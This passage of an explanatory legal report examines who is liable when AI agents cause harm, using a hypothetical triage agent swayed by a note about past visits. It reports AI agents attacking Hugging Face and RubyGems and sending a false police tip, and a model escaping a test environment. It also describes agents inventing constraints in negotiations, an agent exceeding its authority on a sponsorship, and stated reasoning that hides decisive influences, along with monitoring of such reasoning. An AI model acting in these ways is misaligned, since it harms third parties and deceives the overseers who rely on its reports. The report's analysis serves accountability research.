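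The section does not affect other defences. If the injury had happened in California, the product company could not argue in its defence that the agent had decided by itself to use the note. It could still present evidence that the note probably made no difference, that nobody could have foreseen its effect, or that the nurse was partly at fault. The patient would still have to prove negligence, and a 47 per cent chance is less than even.

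In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold Workday responsible for decisions its customers made using its software. Derek Mobley alleges that the company's recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. US employment law mainly applies to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California still allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

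The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces these laws, had supported this theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the court wanted, in part, to avoid loopholes in liability. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the action may include millions of applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that claims under California's own discrimination law survived in June 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* adds that in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

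These rulings allow the applicants to try to prove that Workday's software discriminated, but none decided whether it did. The applicants claim disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the motive. Missing or misleading reasoning is less of an obstacle for them than in the hospital case, because they can rely on statistics from many decisions and don't have to prove what caused one particular rejection.

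The agency theory may not help the injured patient much, because it depends on how employment statutes define an employer and because the hospital gave the final decision on each ranking to a nurse. But if nurses almost never changed the agent's rankings, a lawyer could argue that the hospital had in practice delegated triage to the software.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a more general use of agency law in *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper from May. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who is often bound by what the agent does. AI systems do much the same in practice, but the law does not recognise them as persons, so Gervais and Nay call them phantoms. They want courts to attribute an AI's conduct to the people and companies behind it.

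They separate questions of status, attribution and governance. Status concerns who counts as a legal person, and they would not give AI that status. Attribution concerns whom the law treats as having done or intended something. Courts attribute intentions to companies, for example, based on their employees' conduct, even though companies have no minds. Governance covers practical arrangements such as liability rules and insurance. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for what its AI did without deciding whether the AI is conscious or has rights.

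Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

1. how far the system acted on its own initiative
2. how persistently it pursued a goal despite obstacles
3. whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
4. how difficult its behaviour is to explain
5. how risky the setting is and how vulnerable the people are

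One experiment tested persistence by asking an AI agent to build a small web server while files and software were made to fail. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that nobody had told them to claim. The paper uses these results to argue that companies can foresee such behaviour. The experiments were artificial, and the coding agent Claude Code designed, ran and first evaluated them with minimal human steering, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence about AI in general.

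The factors fit some cases much better than others. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took initiative and kept going when their tasks proved impossible, while the triage agent followed its usual routine and reached a bad ranking. The triage agent scores highly on reliance, opacity and setting, but the patient's negligence claim does not depend on intent. The patient would benefit more from the paper's suggestion that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system and can't explain what it did. Those conclusions might decide a case where the probability is close to 50 per cent.

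The proposal also conflicts with the UK statement over vicarious liability. Gervais and Nay cite an employer's responsibility for its employees as a model for AI, whereas the taskforce says the rule cannot apply to something that is not a person. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be careless. A court might have to compare the agent with a competent nurse, other triage software, or what the product company should have built.

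*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Christina Lee, 2025) argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents and needs adapting. One likely difficulty, as in the hospital case, is identifying the principal, since a court could reasonably choose the developer that trained the agent's model, the product company that wrote its instructions, or the hospital that put it to work. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, recommends using the five factors to organise evidence but warns that they are not an established legal test.

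### How audits and oversight records count

Audits and oversight records can help to show whether a party took reasonable care, and the same document can support either side.

| Record | How it could help the party that holds it | How the patient could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the agent | The hospital looked for hidden influences before using the product | The audit found the note's influence and the hospital did nothing |
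| Tests of nurses | Managers based staffing on evidence | Managers knew that nurses missed more errors with less time |
| Confirmation times | Nurses usually spent several minutes on each alarm | The nurse confirmed this ranking in 39 seconds |
| Record of overrides | Nurses regularly disagreed with the agent | Nobody had changed a ranking for months |
| History of updates | The product company fixed faults promptly | The company knew about the risk and had taken responsibility for it |

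The date of an audit report can matter as much as its findings. Suppose an auditor reports on 1 March that the note "attends often" lowers some patients' rankings. If one of those patients is injured on 3 March, the hospital may have had no reasonable chance to respond. If the injury is on 1 June and the note is still reaching the agent, the hospital can no longer argue the harm was unforeseeable. Even a temporary instruction to recheck patients with the note would have been some evidence of care.

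The law gives organisations several reasons to examine their AI systems, even if some might conclude that it is safer not to. The UK statement says that a professional who fails to investigate an AI system properly before using it is likely to be in breach of duty. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that deliberately avoids available tests may be treated as if it knew the risk. Missing records can also lead a court to favour the patient's evidence, whereas complete records allow the product company to show that the note's proven effect was below 50 per cent.

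An audit protects its holder only for what it covers, so neither a management certificate nor an audit of the underlying model would show that anyone had tested for the note. Without a pass mark for faithful reasoning, the court would need experts to explain what a careful hospital or developer would have checked at the time.

Clyde & Co advises defendants to preserve evidence of training, validation, warnings and human oversight. It also recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they used one, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. A triage nurse could not write all that for every ranking. A short note of what she checked herself, such as "saw patient, abdomen soft, pain 4 out of 10", would be much better evidence of independent judgement than a standard sentence saying she had reviewed the agent's recommendation.

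## How product liability works and how a claim is proved

In a negligence claim, the injured patient has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The published text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An older product counts as new if it is substantially modified after the start date.

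The directive does not apply in England, so suppose instead that the hospital is in Germany, the product company launched the triage agent in January 2027, and the injury happened that spring.

### Software, and the harms that count

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on the hospital's own computers or the hospital uses it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

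Information is not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for the content of an e-book. The product company would probably have a weak defence if it argued that a ranking is only information, because the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) contrast the content of digital files with software that causes damage when it runs.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is less clear how courts will treat an open-weight model that a large company gives away, because the recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, and a model's published parameters are not source code.

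The claimant must be a human being who has suffered one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally

The patient's injury qualifies, and national law determines how much to add for pain and suffering. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has no claim under the directive, because financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves. The person would have to rely on other laws.

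### Whom the patient can sue

The product company is the obvious defendant. The patient can also sue the model developer as the manufacturer of a component, but only if the model was defective and made the agent defective. If both companies are liable, each is liable for the whole loss, so a patient owed €1 million can collect all of it from whichever company can pay. A liability cap in the hospital's purchase contract does not affect the patient's claim.

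If the product company is outside the EU, the patient can sue the product's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a business that stores or dispatches the product may be liable. A distributor becomes liable if the patient asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month.

The directive usually does not apply to the hospital, because it covers products and not services such as medical care. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified the product without the company's consent. Otherwise, the patient's claim against the hospital is still for negligence.

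### When a triage agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and concerns the public at large, so neither this patient's hopes nor the company's good intentions matter. Courts consider the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and intended users, any relevant safety rules, and any ability to keep learning. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is and a triage agent arguably is, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

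Several details of product liability law help the patient. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, so a nurse who accepts a plausible ranking in 39 seconds may be using the agent in a way the company should have expected. A warning that "staff must check all rankings" cannot make an unsafe product safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so it gains little by arguing that nobody told the agent to use the note.

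A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule suits software because every hospital using the same version has in effect the same product. If one patient wins, the next patient's claim could be much easier to prove, at least where the files contain similar notes.

However, the agent does not have to be perfect. A later update that ignores the note would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. The company could also argue that the public accepts some triage errors because experienced nurses make them too.

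### The order to disclose evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The patient could meet the plausibility test with the hospital's timeline and a doctor's opinion that the symptoms called for a higher ranking. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive does not define "plausibility", so national courts may interpret it differently.

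The patient should ask for the agent's instructions, the exact input, the version history, the company's test results and any complaints about similar rankings. Courts can require the company to compile or classify what it has and present it in an understandable form, so a folder of log files alone might not be enough. Reed Smith warns companies that disclosure may reach their in-house lawyers' messages, which are not privileged in many member states.

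A company cannot refuse a request for documents solely because they contain trade secrets. A judge can limit who sees a document, restrict access to the hearing or allow only a redacted copy. Jones Day reports doubts about whether existing Dutch safeguards protect companies well enough. A company would have good reason to complain if a competitor obtained its agent's instructions through a lawsuit.

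Article 9 has two gaps that matter for AI reasoning. First, it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the product company may never have received the raw chain of thought. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the patient might also have to sue the model developer to get the text. Second, Article 9 probably does not oblige a company to rerun its agent, because producing a thousand new rankings goes beyond compiling existing records. The patient may need a court-appointed expert to run the agent again.

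### The presumptions

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that a court accepts as proved unless the other side disproves it. Article 10 contains five.

| What triggers it | What the court presumes | How it might arise in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | The company withholds the agent's instructions |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent lacks logging that the law requires |
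| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | The agent ranks every patient last |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link | A patient ranked too low gets worse while waiting |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can tell why the agent chose this ranking |

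The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A believable ranking that turns out to be wrong is a much less obvious malfunction, so the patient probably could not use this presumption.

The presumption for excessive difficulty is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The recitals mention machine learning, as well as causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The patient would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but would not have to explain the agent's characteristics or why they make proof hard. The company may contest the difficulty, the defect and the causal link.

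The directive's recitals describe the presumptions as easing the burden of proof without reversing it. According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft law treats them as a reversal in practice. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can use that wording.

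### Missing logs and the late start of the AI Act's duties

A court presumes a defect if the agent cannot record events that the law requires it to record, because this breaches a safety requirement. The recitals give this example. The court also presumes a defect if the logs exist and the company refuses to produce them.

A log that the company lawfully deleted after six months fits neither description well, because the agent could record events and the company no longer has the log to disclose. The consequences would then depend on national rules on lost evidence.

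An agent launched in January 2027 falls under the new liability rules almost eleven months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December. If the agent kept no logs that spring, the patient could not use the AI Act to establish a breach. The same may be true years later if the agent's design has not changed significantly.

Other safety law may fill part of the gap. If the agent is a medical device, the EU's medical device rules already require its manufacturer to manage risks and validate the software, and a breach of those requirements could trigger the presumption. The hospital's own failings, such as having too few nurses on a Saturday night, would not trigger it, because they don't make the product non-compliant.

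Even once the duties apply, a missing chain of thought would help the patient only if a court interpreted the duty to log "events" as covering chains of thought.

### The defences

Under Article 11, a company can escape liability by proving one of several facts. Some are simple, such as that it never put the product on the market, or that a legal requirement caused the defect. No law requires a triage agent to read remarks about past visits, so the second defence would not apply if reading them caused the defect.

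A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is narrow for software because the company remains liable for defects caused by updates and connected services under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If a model update in March 2027 first made the agent sensitive to the note, the product company would still be liable.

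The model developer has a better defence. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions its customer gave it. If the product company told the agent to "consider previous attendance", the developer could reasonably blame that design. If the model marked down frequent visitors without any such instruction, this defence would be weaker.

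The development risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. Researchers have been changing inputs and comparing answers since at least 2023, and testing the system with and without the note requires no scientific advance. The company might say that it read thousands of chains of thought and saw no mention of past visits. That would explain why it missed the defect but would not show that the defect was undiscoverable, because published experiments had shown that models leave out such influences.

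Member states may drop this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

A third party's acts do not reduce an injured person's compensation, so the nurse's mistake does not lower what the company owes the patient. The company could still argue that the nurse, not the agent, caused the injury. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

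### The patient's claim and the 47 per cent

When the investigators reran the case, the agent ranked the patient as non-urgent 58 times in 100 with the note and 31 times in 100 without it. These figures imply a probability of at least 47 per cent that the note caused the non-urgent ranking, just short of the more than 50 per cent needed to prove causation in the English negligence claim.

Under the directive, the patient would first ask for disclosure. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. If it cooperated, the reruns would be good evidence of a defect, because two words unrelated to the patient's symptoms nearly doubled the number of low rankings. The patient would not need to show that a careful company would have tested for this.

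The patient would then rely on the presumption for typical damage. Getting worse in a waiting room is the kind of harm one expects when a triage tool ranks people too low. If the court agreed, it would presume the causal link, and the company would have to disprove it. The same reruns would now be the company's problem:

- chance that the note caused the ranking ≥ 47%
- chance that it made no difference ≤ 100% − 47% = 53%

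A 53 per cent chance is unlikely to satisfy a German court, which normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, not just that it is more likely than not. Where the lower standard ordinarily applies, 53 per cent might be enough. But the company would have to show that the true figure was close to that maximum, and 100 runs of each version give only a rough estimate. When the evidence is this evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose.

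The company's best reply is that the damage is not typical of this defect. Under the recitals, courts should rely mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any about triage agents. The company could add that the note changed the result in as few as 27 of 100 runs.

If that reply succeeded, the patient could rely on excessive difficulty instead, but would have to show that the defect was "a likely cause" of the damage. The directive gives no number for "likely". If it means more than 50 per cent, the minimum of 47 per cent is again too low. But a court might accept a lower figure, because the recitals contrast this test with national standards that often require a high degree of probability.

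The patient also has a way round the 47 per cent, which is to define the defect more broadly. Even without the note, the agent ranked this seriously ill patient as non-urgent 31 times in 100. The patient could argue that the product was unsafe because it ranked such people too low so often, whatever the reason. Let s be the number of low rankings in 100 runs that the public would have to accept from a safe product:

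- share of low rankings due to the defect ≥ (58 − s) ÷ 58

If s is 31, the result is 47 per cent. If doctors persuade the court that a safe product would make this mistake no more than ten times in 100, the result rises to at least 83 per cent. It exceeds 50 per cent, in the patient's favour, whenever s is below 29. The argument therefore shifts from two words in a file to how good a triage product has to be. Doctors can give evidence on that without knowing anything about the model's internals.

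In either version, the patient still needs medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury.

### Where the directive is national law

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which every member state had to pass by 9 December 2026, but many were late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The other entries below combine Reed Smith's survey of all 27 states with later information on central and eastern Europe from Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

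| Progress | Member states | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia | By early December 2026 |
| Draft, but no law | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania, Slovenia | November 2026 |
| Draft, but no law | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden | Late summer 2026 |
| First steps, no published draft | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia | Late summer 2026 |
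| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | Late summer 2026 |

Some of the states in the last three rows may have acted since. The Dutch bill, for instance, was already before parliament.

A patient in a country that has not passed a law implementing the directive generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Wolf Theiss reports that Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products placed on the market from 9 December.

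### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault, such as the patient's negligence claim against the hospital. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, Article 3 would have let courts order a high-risk system's user, as well as its developer, to disclose evidence about it. A person whose request for evidence was refused could have applied for an order before filing a claim. Courts could also have ordered the parties to preserve evidence, which would have helped the patient in the first weeks after the injury. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

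Under Article 4, a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output if the claimant established a relevant fault and proved that the output led to the damage, and if it was "reasonably likely" that the fault had influenced the output. A 47 per cent chance would very probably have counted as reasonably likely.

Faults relevant to the hospital included ignoring the instructions for use and giving the system data irrelevant to its purpose. The note "attends often" could well be such data. The directive would also have covered harm to fundamental rights, so it might have helped the person refused a loan.

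But the presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. A hospital could have pointed to the reruns, so the patient's careful investigation might have worked against the claim. The proposal's recitals also excluded harm from a human decision where the AI had only given advice, and the nurse's confirmation might have put the case in that category.

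The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and published the formal notice that October. The official reason, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), was that no agreement was foreseeable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a year later Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament were calling for new liability rules.

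### Whether AI software is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and many states developed it for physical goods. Courts have often refused to treat ideas and information as products. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release people before trial. It held that the score was not a product under the state's law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it consisted of information and recommendations.

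*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was more favourable to the claimant. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

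In 2023, a federal judge in California had similarly examined platforms' features one by one in litigation over social media and young people. This approach suits software because a single app can contain both protected speech and an age check that doesn't work.

If the hospital were in the United States, the product company could cite *Rodgers* and argue that its rankings are recommendations to a nurse. The patient would respond that the company sells the agent commercially, and would base the claim on a design choice, the decision to pass the note to the agent. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, that claim would have a reasonable chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss, but the outcome would be far from certain and could differ from state to state.

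### Other ways to obtain the reasoning

A patient who is not yet ready to sue may be able to ask for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people this right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital would have to explain clearly the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so the patient probably could not rely on it before December 2027.

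Article 86 does not entitle anyone to see the chain of thought. If the hospital just copied the agent's stated reasons, the patient would receive a clear explanation about pulse and temperature that left out the note.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The court said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

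That comes close to the auditor's test. The patient would learn more from "Without the words 'attends often', the agent would have ranked you non-urgent about half as often" than from the whole chain of thought. The hospital could object that the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and that a nurse confirmed this one. The patient would reply that the ranking was decisive in practice, as the credit score was in the SCHUFA case.

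The court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access because a trade secret is involved.

In American litigation, a party can demand any relevant material that is not privileged if the request is proportionate. Judges protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them. Orders to produce material can be very large. In November 2025, a judge in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But the federal rules are milder than Article 10 about lost electronic records. A court may generally tell a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

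### What a chain of thought proves in court

A stored chain of thought is good evidence of what the model wrote, if an audit trail shows that nobody has altered it. It may also show what the nurse had in front of her. Neither use requires the reasoning to be faithful. If the text included "attends often, can wait" and the nurse confirmed the ranking anyway, that would matter to a claim against the hospital even if the remark had no effect on the agent.

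It is much weaker as evidence of why the agent ranked the patient as it did. Suppose the product company shows the court that the chain of thought never mentioned past visits, and argues that the note was irrelevant. The auditor's invented test of 200 files gives an idea of what this silence is worth. The chain of thought left out the note for 51 of the 65 patients whom it moved down, and for 45 of the 55 who were non-urgent either way. Taking 47 per cent as the starting estimate:

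- silence when the note mattered = 51 ÷ 65 ≈ 78%
- silence when it did not = 45 ÷ 55 ≈ 82%
- odds after silence = (47 ÷ 53) × (78 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.85, or a probability of 46%

The company's evidence lowers the probability by one percentage point. A mention of the note would have raised it to about 51 per cent, which is just enough to win in England. A court should be very reluctant to decide a case on that basis, because the difference between 78 and 82 per cent could easily be due to chance.

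The silence would be stronger evidence if the agent nearly always disclosed such influences. If it mentioned the note 95 per cent of the time when the note mattered, and never when it didn't, silence would cut the probability that the note mattered from 47 to about 4 per cent. Courts therefore need test results for the same model and the same kind of influence before they can give its reasoning much weight.

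German judges evaluate evidence freely and could take all this into account. American courts also have to decide whether a jury may see the evidence. The rule against hearsay, which limits the use of statements made outside court, usually does not exclude a machine's output, because the rule covers only statements by people. The remaining question is whether the output is reliable.

A committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness but the evidence would normally need one. The evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

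Under that rule, the product company could not offer the jury a chain of thought as the explanation for the ranking without showing that this model's stated reasons reliably identify what decided its rankings. The company could hardly show that for an agent that discloses the note in about a fifth of the cases where it mattered. The patient would face the same obstacle with a chain of thought that gave the note as the reason. Either side could still call an expert to present reruns, if the expert's methods met the existing standard.

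## Proposals for changing who answers for AI decisions

The injured patient might well lose in England and win in Germany on the same evidence. Some lawyers think courts can decide such cases under existing law, while others want to change who pays or what a claimant must prove. Three questions help in judging their proposals: whether the cost falls on someone who could have prevented the harm, whether that party can pay, and whether companies gain by keeping readable records or by discarding them.

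### Leaving the law alone

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law can cope as it is. In the United States, Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, takes a similar view of consumer protection and product liability law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes him as saying that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is deadlocked. Clarkson has a business interest in this view, but relying on existing law has the advantage that an injured person can sue now without waiting for a new statute.

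Courts also don't always need to understand a model to decide who was at fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The triage agent's mistake is less obvious, since careful nurses also rank some sick patients too low. Ranking a patient with no pulse as non-urgent would be much closer to running a red light.

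Nobody yet knows what courts will count as reasonable care, which is the weakness of waiting for them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms for all four are still forming. But Calo argues that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

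Kolt (2026) finds agency law a useful guide to the problems but doubts that legal doctrine is enough, because making AI agents visible and somebody liable for them will take new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl (2026) would rather start with software engineering than impose rules for humans on software. They point to client-server designs, in which one program sends requests and another grants or refuses them. Such designs arguably provide stronger control than the law has over a human agent. For example, the hospital's records server could block the triage agent's requests for past visits, so the note would never reach the agent.

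Some people also use liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, criticises the investor Joe Lonsdale for doing so. Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but thinks liability is pointless without suitable regulation. That goes too far, because the patient's complaint that nobody checked the waiting room for three hours needs no AI law. Marcus's argument is more persuasive for the claim about the note, which depends on records that a regulator could have required.

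### Making unmonitorable reasoning a legal risk

In November 2026, O'Keefe and Winter argued that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. They begin with the summer's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

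Readable reasoning matters in such cases because liability often depends on what someone knew or intended. In the Hugging Face case, investigators learned the agents' motives from their chains of thought. Readable reasoning can also help stop an attack. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running that monitor at the time.

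A legislature could build on this argument in at least two ways. It could require developers to measure monitorability, keep raw chains of thought and report any decline, which would turn the voluntary requests of the July 2025 position paper into duties. It could also let courts presume a fact against a developer if the developer's design choice had made that fact impossible to establish. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect monitoring to become more important as people use AI in higher-stakes settings.

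A law that only required developers to expose the chain of thought would not be enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that current evidence does not establish that the exposed text is faithful. The triage agent could comply by writing about pulse and temperature even if an irrelevant fact had influenced its decision. Lawmakers could instead require evidence that a monitor catches specified problems, including the influence of irrelevant facts.

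The legal penalty in such a rule would also discourage developers from building models that reason more efficiently but leave no readable chain. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of research on these models, which do their intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states. Developers might still be able to monitor them in another way. In an experiment by Ramjee that the paper cites, examining the internal states of a deliberately compromised model revealed misaligned reasoning even when its output looked fine. A rule about what a monitor can detect, rather than one requiring written English, would leave room for methods like this.

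### Dividing responsibility by control

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts divide responsibility according to how the person and the AI system shared the planning. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action through plans that fit together and that each participant adjusts to the other's. Yao claims only that AI systems behave enough like partners for users to trust them and do less checking, not that they really share plans with people. The law already has rules for similar relationships between people.

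| Interaction | Who decides | Closest existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool | The person controls each step | Defective products and inadequate warnings |
| Agent follows the person's goal | The person sets the goal, the agent chooses the means | Control over independent contractors |
| Person follows the agent's advice | The agent recommends, the person decides whether to act | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
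| Autonomous drift | The agent changes its own subgoals without checking with the user | Employees who leave their assigned work; strict product liability |

The test is to find where the run departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a sponsorship.

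The nurse is in the third row of the table because she acts on the agent's recommendation. The hospital authorised the agent to rank patients by urgency. That task may have included opening the page of past visits, since an old illness can matter, but it did not include ranking a patient lower just for attending often. If the product company had instructed the agent to count attendance, the departure from the task began with the company. If not, the agent chose to count attendance itself and never showed the nurse that reason, so she couldn't reject it. Either way, much of the responsibility moves from the nurse to the product company. The hospital would keep a share if its staffing explains why she had only 39 seconds.

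Yao wants courts to rely on interaction logs because research on how networks work internally cannot yet support a legal judgment. This works well for the sponsorship, because the departure was an action that a log would record. A log would not show the note's influence, so the patient would still need the reruns and face the 47 per cent.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers to address such gaps. It would require an agent to check its constraints, disclose the basis for its statements, confirm important steps with the user and keep logs that investigators could use. Under that standard, the patient could argue that an agent falls short if it leaves out a decisive reason.

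### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user has less control over what it does. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a European policy brief, proposes moving liability from users to developers as autonomy increases. It sorts agents into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the user supervises narrow tasks and remains mostly liable. Responsibility starts to shift at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, developers bear more of it because the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement. A legislature could go further and make developers at the top levels strictly liable.

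The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whichever company was best placed to prevent the accident. In the hospital case, the patient would receive the £1 million first, and the companies would argue about the note afterwards. Interface also proposes that agents log their decisions, because insurers and courts need to know when the user lost control.

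Developers are in a good position to prevent harm. Rane (2026) argues that the creators of AI systems know to expect unexpected behaviour, while consumers do not. Lior says that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In the case of the note, the product company could have done more to prevent harm than the model developer, because it decided which parts of the file the agent could read.

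Insurance could make the cost manageable. Suppose 100 hospitals like this one use the same agent and, across all of them, its bad rankings cause five injuries a year at £1 million each:

- cost per patient = £5 million ÷ 2 million patients = £2.50

A single damages award could bankrupt an uninsured start-up. Insuring it would also be risky, because a faulty update would reach all 100 hospitals on the same day, and 50 injuries in one year would cost the insurer ten times what it had planned for. Car insurers are less exposed to a single mistake because most car accidents are unrelated.

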